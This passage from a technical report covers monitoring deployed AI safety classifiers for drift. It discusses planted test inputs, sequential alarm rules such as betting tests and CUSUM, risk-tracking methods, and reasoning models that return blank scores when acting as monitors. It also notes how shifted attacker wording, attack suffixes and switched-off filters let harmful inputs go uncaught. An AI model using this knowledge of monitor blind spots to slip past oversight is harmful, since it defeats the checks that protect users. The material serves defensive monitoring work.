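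Suppose the operator sends 200 known harmful conversations whose scores have the same distribution as those of real ones. A healthy classifier catches about 191 of them, with a standard deviation of 3. If the classifier changes so that all harmful scores fall by 1, it catches about 150, with a standard deviation of 6. A result of 170, halfway between, would be almost seven standard deviations too low for the healthy classifier and more than three too high for the altered one. Fifty tests would usually be enough to detect a change this large. Smaller changes are harder to detect, since two standard errors on 200 tests is about 3 percentage points.

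The tests should enter the system where users' messages do, so that they pass through the same software before reaching the classifier. During the Cloudflare fault, tests sent straight to a separate copy of the bot-detection model might have passed while the live system was giving every request a score of zero. The operator also needs a private record of which inputs are tests, so that they don't count in the traffic statistics or trigger bans or reports to the police. That record must stay out of the classifier's input, or the classifier may score the tests differently from real traffic.

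The test set needs enough cases that score near the threshold, because a classifier can drift and still catch nearly all the easy ones. If the 200 conversations were obvious attacks with an average score of 6 instead of 4, a healthy classifier would catch all 200, and after the same fall it would still catch about 199.

It also needs separate results for each family of attack. If there are ten families with 20 tests each, and the detection rate for one family falls from 100% to 11%, catches in that family drop from 20 to about 2. That drop is obvious in the family's own results, but harder to notice in the total, where it is only 18 fewer catches across 200 tests.

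### What planted tests miss

The expected 150 catches assume that the cause of the drift also affects the tests. A faulty model update or a change in how the software cuts long inputs would affect them, but a new attack would not. If scores on real harmful inputs fell by 1 because attackers had changed their wording, the classifier would still catch about 191 of the old tests while missing a quarter of real attacks. A good result therefore shows that the classifier still works on the kinds of input in the test set, but the detection rate on real traffic may be much lower.

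Refreshing the tests narrows this gap. The best new material is real missed cases, which come from audits, user complaints and incident investigations. Conversations that scored just above the threshold and that reviewers confirmed as harmful are also useful, because a slight drift would turn them into missed cases. People hired to attack the system can supply methods that have not yet appeared in traffic. Testers can also add longer, translated and multi-turn versions of existing tests, since the probes for Gemini that did well on short attacks often failed on long or gradual ones.

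New tests are often harder than the ones they replace, so a drop in the catch rate after a refresh can look like drift. To avoid this, the operator can keep part of the set fixed, rotate the rest, and run each new test on a stored copy of the healthy classifier before using it. When the policy changes, someone must relabel the whole set. Any test that enters the classifier's training data must be removed from the set, because the classifier may have memorised it without learning to recognise similar examples.

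### When the alarm changes the outcome

Some labels come from events rather than reviewers. A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, and a hospital learns that a patient was in danger when the patient deteriorates. If an alarm leads someone to block the payment or treat the patient, that event may never happen. These labels then exist mainly for cases the classifier let pass, a problem known as selective labels. A successful alarm can also look like a false one, because the treated patient stays well.

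This problem is smaller for chatbot filters, because a reviewer can usually still read a refused request. But when a filter cuts off a reply, nobody can see what the rest would have contained, and a banned user sends no further messages from that account.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, worked out when a hospital can monitor a risk model using only untreated patients. They use "performativity" to describe predictions that alter the outcomes they predict. Their main example is TREWS, a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors are more likely to give antibiotics to patients with high predicted risk, so the untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk.

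This can make a model seem to improve when only the doctors' behaviour has changed. Suppose a model correctly gives 800 patients a 5% risk of shock and 200 patients a 50% risk, and the hospital counts it as predicting shock for the 200. If nobody received extra treatment, its predictions would be wrong for 40 of the first group and 100 of the second, an error rate of 14%. If doctors treat half of the high-risk group, the error rate among the remaining 900 patients is 10%. Once they trust the model enough to treat nine in ten, the error rate among the remaining 820 is 6.1%.

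Weighting can correct this in principle. If doctors treat nine in ten high-risk patients, each of the 20 untreated ones counts as ten, and the error rate returns to 14%. But the hospital has to know the treatment probabilities, which shift as doctors gain or lose trust in the model. As the model improves, those probabilities move closer to zero or one, which gives a few patients very large weights.

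Feng and colleagues instead track the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk. In the example, among patients with a predicted risk of 50%, half of those left untreated go into shock, whether doctors treat half of the group or nine-tenths of it. For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, the equivalent measures are precision and the share of negative predictions that are correct.

The method is valid under either of two conditions. Under conditional exchangeability,

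Yₜ(0) ⊥ Aₜ | f̂ₜ(Xₜ), Fₜ.

Here Yₜ(0) is the outcome that patient t would have without extra treatment, Aₜ is the treatment decision, f̂ₜ(Xₜ) is the predicted risk and Fₜ is everything recorded earlier. The symbol ⊥ means that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the treatment decision carries no information about the outcome without extra treatment. This holds if doctors act only on the prediction. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the hospital can compare patients who match on those facts too.

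Doctors may also notice things that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks. The method can still detect a change if the resulting bias stays constant at each risk level. Suppose doctors treat the sickest-looking patients, so that untreated patients with a 50% predicted risk go into shock only 40% of the time. If the true risk rises to 60%, the untreated rate rises to 50% with the same bias. Both rates are 10 points too low, but the measured rise is correct. If doctors become better at spotting the sickest patients, the bias changes, which can look like drift in the model.

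The researchers tested their monitor, which keeps a running sum of the gaps between outcomes and predictions, in simulations where risk changed most among patients with the highest predictions. When doctors' trust in the model was low or medium, it detected the change more often than either a Bayesian or a weighted monitor. When trust was high, it did about as well as the Bayesian monitor, while the weighted monitor never detected the change, even though it was given the exact treatment probabilities. Detection was generally slower when trust was higher, because fewer high-risk patients remained untreated.

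They also applied the monitor to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using 2,434 patient records from the University of California, San Francisco. It raised an alarm in late 2020. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, but the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the team had set the monitor to accept a 20% risk of a false alarm. The result is therefore more a demonstration of the method than strong evidence of drift.

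When the researchers continually retrained the model, the monitor raised no alarm, even though the model's AUC was only 0.54 to 0.59, barely better than guessing. A model can be correct on average at every level of predicted risk and still fail to separate patients who will become ill from those who won't. The monitor therefore does not replace measuring the detection rate.

The outcome rates can supply one, however, because the hospital knows every patient's score. If r(s) is the rate of harm at score s without intervention and w(s) is the share of all inputs with that score, then

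detection rate = Σₛ>τ r(s)w(s) / Σₛ r(s)w(s).

This requires some untreated cases above the threshold, and there are none if every alarm triggers an intervention. A bank could let through a small random share of flagged low-value payments and weight them by the inverse of that share, but a hospital can't withhold antibiotics at random from patients it believes to be in danger.

### Precision on production images

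OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier is meant for new images, which platforms cannot find by matching uploads against lists of known files. The card reports an offline evaluation on already labeled images and an online evaluation that measures precision.

In the production test, human reviewers confirmed 72% of alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) attributes the 72% to fal, an early tester of the classifier, and specifies that it applies to high-confidence flags.

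Precision among high scores is a poor guide to how many cases are missed. In the worked example, 94% of conversations that score above 4 are harmful, but only half of all harmful conversations score that high. If the scores of harmful conversations fall by 1, precision above 4 is still 83%, but only 16% of harmful conversations score above 4.

The 72% precision also depends on how common abuse is among the images fal receives. On a platform where abuse is a tenth as common, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 20%, if the images were otherwise similar.

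Two other early users measured different things, according to Newsroom America. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit measured a detection rate for only one kind of material, and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, which makes each flag about twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 = 1.9). Both tools were compared on the same uploads, so their detection rates must be about equal. But because the total number of abusive images is unknown, the comparison cannot show whether that rate is 95% or 50%.

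The offline evaluation measured detection using restricted data from past cases at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. The share of images it missed was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for the first group as for the others.

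Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this implies unequal protection in practice only if the test set resembles real material. The overall detection rate also depends on each group's share of the abusive images. If the classifier detected 88% of abusive images from all other groups, its overall rate would be 85% when one abusive image in ten came from the group with the lowest rate, and 80% when three in ten did. Reviewing flagged images in production would not have exposed the gap, because reviewers never saw the images the classifier missed.

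## Deciding when a change is large enough to raise a health alarm

Alarm counts, headroom, and the results of audits and planted tests all vary from day to day, even when the classifier is healthy, so a health monitor needs a rule for which changes should raise a health alarm. An ordinary significance test is a poor rule because, if it runs every day, it will raise some alarms by chance. With a million scores a day, it will also raise them for real changes that are too small to matter.

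### Repeated checks

Suppose a monitor tests the scores once a day at the usual 5% level, so a healthy classifier has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. Testing at the 1% level lowers this to 26%, but the probability over a year is still 97%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it on a stable model.

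Testing for a change after every new result makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common way of monitoring a language model that grades another AI product's answers. Each time a new grade arrived, a test at the 5% level compared the model's recent grades with human ones. This method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

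In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms from five drift detectors on Adult Income, a census dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 records. Each run simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily batches drawn from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

Three of the detectors were the KS test, MMD and LSDD, which measures the squared difference between two density curves. The fourth, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell new data from old and raises an alarm if its AUC reaches 0.6. The fifth, the population stability index (PSI), is popular in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into ten bins and compares each bin's share of the new batch, pᵢ, with its share of the reference data, qᵢ:

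PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 raises an alarm. The table shows how many of the 30 days had a false alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

| Detector | 50 inputs a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
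| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

PSI does badly on small batches because its alarm level of 0.2 ignores sample size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n inputs. For 50 inputs that is 0.18, just under the alarm level, and each of the 14 features could exceed it by chance. With a million inputs a day, the same alarm level is too high. If the harmless scores in the worked example drifted upward, PSI would reach 0.2 only after they had risen by about 0.45, when the false-positive rate would already be about 3%.

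The false-alarm rates for KS, LSDD and MMD look too low. A single daily test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 5% of days, but across all ten batch sizes in the study, these three raised alarms on only 0.6% to 1.1% of days. Singh also tried a stricter, corrected level of about 0.7% and writes that it greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's tables give identical counts for both levels, and the stricter level may have been applied in both cases. The study is therefore weak evidence that the correction helps, though it is still good evidence about PSI on small batches.

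A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss drift. When Singh raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, MMD detected almost none of the shifts, while KS raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift.

### Tolerance limits

With a million harmless conversations a day, chance moves the measured false-positive rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 1.03% is three times that, so it would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, even though it adds only 300 false alarms a day to the existing 10,000. More data makes this problem worse, because no two weeks of traffic are exactly alike and a large enough sample will reveal some difference between them.

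The size of a change in the inputs is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, compared income predictions across US states. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from those in California by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

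A health monitor should therefore test whether an error rate has passed a stated limit, not whether anything has changed. The limit depends on how much harm the errors do. The operator in the worked example might decide that users and reviewers can tolerate up to 20,000 false alarms a day (a false-positive rate of 2%), and that it will accept at most 100 missed cases a day (a tenth of the harmful conversations).

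These two limits need separate tests, one on inputs known to be harmless and one on inputs known to be harmful, because missed cases barely change overall accuracy.

A limit must also allow for sampling error in the alarm threshold, which can give a healthy classifier an actual false-positive rate of 1.2% instead of 1%.

### A running bet

Repeated checks can share the permitted probability of a false alarm. For example, if day i receives a share proportional to 1/i², the shares can be scaled so that their sum never exceeds the total, however long monitoring lasts. But with a total of 5%, the test on day 30 would use a level of 0.0034%, so drift would have to be large to raise an alarm.

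A sequential test carries evidence over from one day to the next, and the operator can check the result after every input. It works like a gambler betting against the hypothesis that the classifier is healthy. For example, an operator with a supply of inputs known to be harmless could use it to test whether the false-positive rate has doubled from 1% to 2%.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Send the next input through the classifier. If the classifier flags it, multiply the stake by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, because a flag is twice as likely at a 2% rate as at 1%.
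3. If the classifier doesn't flag it, multiply the stake by 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99.
4. Raise a health alarm if the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm. For α = 1%, that is a stake of 100.

At a true rate of 1%, this is a fair game because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1. If the true rate is below 1%, the gambler loses on average.

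Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, turns this into a guarantee. Let Mₜ be the stake after t inputs. If the stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no expected gain at any step, then

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

The bound holds because, if the gambler could reach 100 with a probability above 1%, stopping there would leave the gambler with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a game without expected gains. The bound covers every t at once, so it doesn't matter how often the operator looks or when the monitoring ends.

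Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-valuator* that, when both probabilities are known, using their ratio as the bet makes the logarithm of the gambler's stake grow fastest, on average, if the alternative is true. They use such ratios to stop AI agents whose work is heading for a wrong answer.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a running sum. Each flag adds ln 2 = 0.693, each non-flag subtracts about 0.010, and the alarm level is ln 100 = 4.605. At a true flag rate of 2%, the sum rises by 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.0039 per input on average, so it reaches the alarm level after roughly 4.605 / 0.0039 = 1,180 inputs. Runs vary widely, and about one in ten takes more than 2,200 inputs.

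| True false-positive rate | Average change in the sum per input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0031 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm |
| 1.2% | −0.0017 | About an 8% chance of ever raising an alarm |
| 1.5% | +0.0004 | Alarm after about 11,600 inputs |
| 2% | +0.0039 | Alarm after about 1,180 inputs |
| 3.4% | +0.0138 | Alarm after about 330 inputs |

The second row shows why the limit needs a margin. If the classifier's healthy rate is actually 1.2%, the 1% false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. An operator who can accept a rate of up to 2% should bet against 2% rather than 1%. With 3% as the alternative, each flag multiplies the stake by 1.5, and catching a rise to 3% takes about 2,080 inputs.

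When the bet matches the true rate r, and τ is the limit, the average number of inputs needed is about ln(1/α) / KL(r, τ), where

KL(r, τ) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

The divisor is roughly proportional to the square of the excess over the limit, so a bet designed to catch a rise from 1% to 1.5% needs about 4,200 inputs, nearly four times as many as one designed to catch a rise to 2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

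The same method works for missed cases. Suppose the limit is a 10% miss rate on planted harmful tests and the operator wants to detect a rise to 25%, the rate in the worked example when harmful scores fall by 1. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5, and each catch multiplies it by 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83. If the miss rate is 25%, the stake reaches 100 after about 50 tests.

An operator can also run several bets at once by dividing the initial stake of 1 among them, for example a tenth for each of ten attack families, and raising an alarm when the total reaches 100. One family's stake then has to grow a thousandfold to raise the alarm alone, but this takes few extra tests because the number needed rises only with the logarithm of the required growth. If the detection rate for one family falls to 11% and its bet tests a 10% miss rate against a 50% miss rate, about five tests of that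 family are enough.

The guarantee requires that each new input have at most the stated chance of an error, whatever came before it. Sending the same list of tests every day breaks this condition. If a healthy classifier always flags the same 3 of 200 harmless tests, which is well within chance for a 1% rate, the monitor counts those three flags again every day. The stake then grows by about 8% a day and sets off a false alarm after 58 days.

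Li proposes a betting test that uses a fixed set of human-labelled items to check whether a model has changed. The test draws items from the set at random and compares the model's results on them with its exact starting performance on the full set. It detected an unannounced model update in all 60 runs.

### Restarting with CUSUM

A running bet loses money while the classifier stays healthy. In the false-positive example, its sum is about −31 after 10,000 healthy inputs. If the false-positive rate then doubles, the sum has to recover from −31 before it can reach the alarm threshold, so the alarm takes about 9,150 inputs instead of the 1,180 it would take starting from zero. At 500 planted inputs a day, that is 18 days instead of two or three.

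CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control. After each input,

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is 0.693 for a flag and −0.010 for a non-flag. The monitor raises an alarm when Cₜ reaches ln A, where A is the alarm level for the stake. In effect, the gambler gets a new stake of 1 whenever the old one falls below it.

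The free stakes let the gambler try again forever, so the guarantee no longer holds and a healthy classifier will eventually set off a false alarm. CUSUM instead controls the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length. This is at least A inputs, and in practice it can be much longer.

| Rule | Alarm level for the stake | False alarms from a healthy classifier | Inputs to catch a doubling after 10,000 healthy ones |
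|---|---|---|---|
| Running bet | 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | about 9,150 |
| CUSUM | 100 | One per 39,000 inputs, or 77 days | about 990 |
| CUSUM | 470 | One per 188,000 inputs, or about a year | about 1,380 |

These figures are approximate averages, and the times in days assume 500 inputs a day. For a classifier in service for years, CUSUM with an alarm level of 470 is the better choice, since one false alarm a year is acceptable in exchange for catching a doubling within three days. The running bet suits checks that have a clear starting point, such as the first weeks after a model update.

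A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. One that raised a false alarm on its first input 99% of the time, and otherwise ran for ten million inputs, would average 100,000 inputs. Cao uses a rule like this to show that a bound on the average isn't enough, and instead limits the probability of a false alarm within the first m inputs to m/A. CUSUM also meets this stricter condition. To keep the risk below 1% over a month of 15,000 inputs, the operator would set A to 1.5 million. Detecting a doubling would then take about a week.

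CUSUM also depends on its settings. In Li's tests, the related Page–Hinkley method stayed within its false-alarm budget after careful calibration on healthy streams, but detected the model update only 8% of the time.

### Tracking a deployed model's risk

The bets so far test one fixed rate against another, but an operator may not know the healthy rate exactly or how far it will move. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) provided the first general method for this problem, and most later methods build on it or use it for comparison. Earlier sequential monitors raised an alarm at any departure from the original data. Their method raises one only when a model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a stated tolerance. The loss can be any measure with fixed upper and lower limits, such as one that scores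 an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. From labelled reference data, calculate U, an upper confidence bound on the original risk.
2. After each new label, calculate Lₜ, a lower confidence bound on the average risk since deployment. This bound has to hold at every t simultaneously, so it uses the same mathematics as the running bet.
3. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

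If the two bounds fail with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee doesn't depend on the type of shift, and the inputs can keep changing as long as they are independent. MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* demonstrates a ready-made version that adds a tolerance of 5 percentage points to the 8.0% upper bound on the original error rate, giving an alarm level of 13.0%.

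Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points for increases in the error rate. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the picture. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate past the tolerance, although that change looks the mildest to a person. In a second test, on photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that responded to any change would have raised alarms over the harmless distortions too.

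The weakness of the procedure is that it tracks the average since deployment, so the alarm is slower the longer a classifier has been healthy. If the false-positive rate is 1% for 10,000 inputs and then doubles, the average doesn't reach 1.5% until another 10,000 inputs have passed, and the confidence bound takes even longer to get there.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss of each new input, given everything observed so far, is at most ε, where ε is now the limit itself. The stake is

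Mₜ = Πᵢ (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)),

where zᵢ is the loss on input i, between 0 and 1, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/ε. The alarm comes when Mₜ reaches 1/δ, and the chance of ever raising a false one is at most δ. The 1%-against-2% bet is the special case with λ = 1.01. Here the gambler can choose each λᵢ from past results, betting more when recent losses have been high, so the operator does not have to name an alternative in advance. The method makes no assumption about the shift and doesn't require independent inputs, but it needs the correct label after each prediction.

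The method runs one such bet for every possible alarm threshold at once, which gives the operator a list of thresholds that have not yet failed. The false-alarm guarantee holds for each threshold over time but not for the whole list, so an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best has no guarantee without a further correction.

In one experiment, researchers gradually mixed pictures of house numbers into a stream of ordinary photographs and monitored a detector meant to flag them. Comparing the running average error with the 10% limit produced many false alarms. The betting monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit and tracked the true risk more closely than the other betting methods did. It gave similar results on satellite images in which land use changed over five years.

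The longer a model has been healthy, the longer the monitor takes to detect a decline, because new evidence has to outweigh the early evidence in the model's favour. A sliding window that drops old results makes the monitor react faster, but Timans and colleagues warn that it also raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Adapting to harmless shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects for expected changes in the inputs and tests whether anything else has changed. The method gives each labelled result a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error, and calculates the share of reference results that are at least as strange. If new and old data come from the same source, these shares, called conformal p-values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method tests this by placing bets against an even spread, which can win consistently only if something has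 changed.

When the mix of inputs shifts, WATCH weights the reference results to match the new mix. If a hospital starts seeing younger patients, for example, reference results for young patients count for more. A second bet, which uses only the inputs, determines when this weighting begins and helps diagnose an alarm. If both bets signal a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weighting to correct. If only the main bet does, the cause is probably concept drift.

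The researchers shifted US medical spending data in a way that did not make the model's predictions less reliable. Unlike the weighted bet, the unweighted bet raised an unnecessary alarm. They then introduced concept drift into three datasets and measured the average number of inputs before an alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas with restarts |
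|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, both methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and WATCH is three to five times as fast. With restarts, they control the average run length instead, and the difference in speed nearly disappears on two of the three datasets. Much of WATCH's speed advantage therefore depends on which guarantee the operator wants. The weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but made no clear difference to speed.

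The guarantee requires the estimated weights to be correct. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a missing condition: each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments. A more practical limitation is that WATCH sets no minimum size for a change, so with enough data it can raise an alarm over a change in the correct answers that barely affects the error rate.

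### Monitoring with few labels

All these methods use labels, and labels arrive slowly if reviewers check only a small share of inputs. Cao proves a limit on how fast a monitor can then react. If it labels a share b of inputs while all is well, and uses only past labels to decide when to request more, its worst-case delay is at least about

ln A / KL(r, τ) + 1/b

inputs. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if reviewers label everything once a problem appears. The second is the wait for the first label after the change. A hospital that checks one prediction in 100 may have to wait 100 patients before it gets any evidence at all.

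A monitor can avoid this wait by requesting more labels whenever the inputs look unusual, if the harmful change also affects the inputs. But harmless shifts trigger requests too, and in Cao's experiments they led the monitor to request nearly every label. Cao therefore suggests combining this trigger with regular checks that would catch concept drift.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more information from each label. A second model guesses the labels of many unlabelled inputs, and a few true labels correct its errors. In simplified form, the estimated risk at each step is

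(average loss with guessed labels on unlabelled inputs) + (average of true loss − loss with guessed labels, on labelled inputs).

If the second model makes the deployed model look two percentage points too accurate, the correction offsets those two points on average. Poor guesses therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The full method also adjusts the weight given to the guesses, using only past data. It then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule with the same false-alarm guarantee. The labelled inputs must be a random sample of current traffic.

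In tests, the method received 1 true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. When noise was gradually added to photographs, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the version that uses only true labels. A method without any true labels raised no alarm in the period studied. When a language model answered increasingly hard questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the version that uses only true labels. The guessed labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, a modest gain. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a production system.

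glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a software tutorial, applies this method to a simulated assistant that makes false statements in 28% of conversations, just below a limit of 30%. Each week, a language model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. With no drift, checking a new confidence interval every week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the sequential monitor gave none.

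In a second simulation, the rate of false statements began to rise after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The average since deployment did not pass 30% until week 25, and the monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the current rate was about 55%. The alarm came this late even though the monitor had a loose setting that allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. An operator who uses this kind of monitor for a safeguard should restart it regularly, with a stricter false-alarm limit for each period, or pair it with a CUSUM on planted tests.

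Some methods use no new labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model and calibrates the alarm level in advance. It controlled false alarms in experiments even though the estimates were imperfect. But Zhang and colleagues note that guarantees for label-free methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and no such method can detect pure concept drift.

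The choice of method depends mainly on which labels the operator can get.

| Supply of labels | Method | What raises the alarm | Guarantee when all is well | Main condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests, over a limited period | Running bet | Error rate above a fixed limit | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α | Slow if the fault comes after a long healthy period |
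| Planted tests, indefinitely | CUSUM | Recent error rate above a fixed limit | Average time to a false alarm is at least A inputs | False alarms will eventually occur |
| Random sample of traffic, possibly with delayed labels | Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average risk since deployment above the baseline plus a tolerance | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ | Independent inputs; old results dilute new ones |
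| A label after each prediction | Timans and colleagues | Current risk above a fixed limit | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ for each threshold | No guarantee across thresholds |
| A label after each prediction, with a changing mix of inputs | Prinster and colleagues | Any change that reweighting the inputs can't explain | A limit on either the chance of ever raising a false alarm or the average time to one | Weights must be correct; no tolerance for small changes |
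| A few random labels and many unlabelled inputs | Zhang and colleagues | Average risk since deployment above the baseline plus a tolerance | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ | Modest gain in speed; old results dilute new ones |
| No new labels | *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* | Estimated errors above a calibrated level | Depends on the quality of the error estimates | Cannot detect pure concept drift |

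## Self-checks compared with separate health monitors

Every test described so far depends on the classifier's scores reaching the health monitor. The simplest health check is therefore to confirm that each input got a score, in the right format and within the permitted range.

### Missing scores

Reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer, can fail this check when they act as monitors. In an experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, such models had to rate the risk of a prompt from 0 to 1. With a reply limit of 16 tokens, which included their reasoning, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100.

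The program that read the replies recorded each blank one as 1.0, the highest risk. In an early screening with the same limit, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong at first blamed their safety training. Leong then re-ran nine of the twelve, plus one other model, with a limit of at least 200 tokens. All ten gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.0.

Blank replies were more common on attack prompts. o3 needed 46 tokens to return a valid score half of the time on simple harmless prompts, and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack suffix. The attack prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not be the cause. A limit of 80 tokens would produce valid scores for most of the harmless prompts but fewer than half of the attacks, so a test on harmless prompts alone would miss the problem. Even with at least 200 tokens, o3-mini returned blanks for 9 of 10 harmful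 prompts and o4-mini for 6 of 10. When Leong tested o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, both still gave empty or non-numeric replies.

An operator should therefore treat a missing score as a fault. The program should record it as missing, never as a number, and send the input to a fallback such as a retry with a higher limit or human review. Impossible values are faults too. Leong's files contained scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on the scale from 0 to 1.

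The limit on missing scores has to be low relative to the base rate of harmful inputs. If 0.1% of conversations in the worked example got no score, about 1,000 a day would be unscored, and these could include every harmful one. Planting harmful test conversations can show whether missing scores are concentrated among harmful inputs.

A switched-off filter produces neither scores nor errors. To notice this, the operator has to compare the number of scores with a count of conversations from another source, such as billing records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, which left Anthropic to search the chats for misuse afterwards.

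### Degrees of independence

An operator can choose how far to separate the health monitor from the classifier. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of monitors for systems such as self-driving cars, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the model, from external ones, which act independently of it. External monitors can also differ in how separate they are, because some read the classifier's internal states and others read only its inputs or outputs.

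| Check | Failures it can detect | Failures it shares with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own confidence | Doubtful decisions near the threshold | Confident errors, corrupted inputs |
| A probe on its internal states | Some confident errors | Corrupted inputs, harm that leaves no trace in those states |
| A second model | Attacks tuned to the first model, a faulty update to it | Inputs that are hard for both, corrupted inputs if both receive the same copy |
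| A monitor with separate data, code and staff | Corrupted inputs, missing scores, a filter that is switched off | Inputs that are hard for any monitor, mistakes in a shared policy |

Monitoring a classifier's own confidence takes no extra work, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their raw scores cannot be used to detect failures. Sahoo and colleagues' simulation is an extreme example.

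How much the scores reveal depends on the classifier. Using only the scores, Sandoval and Topcu recovered 70% of the harmful items that the classifier Beaver missed on one dataset, but only 3% of those that WildGuard missed on another. Their probes on the classifiers' internal states recovered 81% and 29%, respectively.

### Probes on the classifier's internal states

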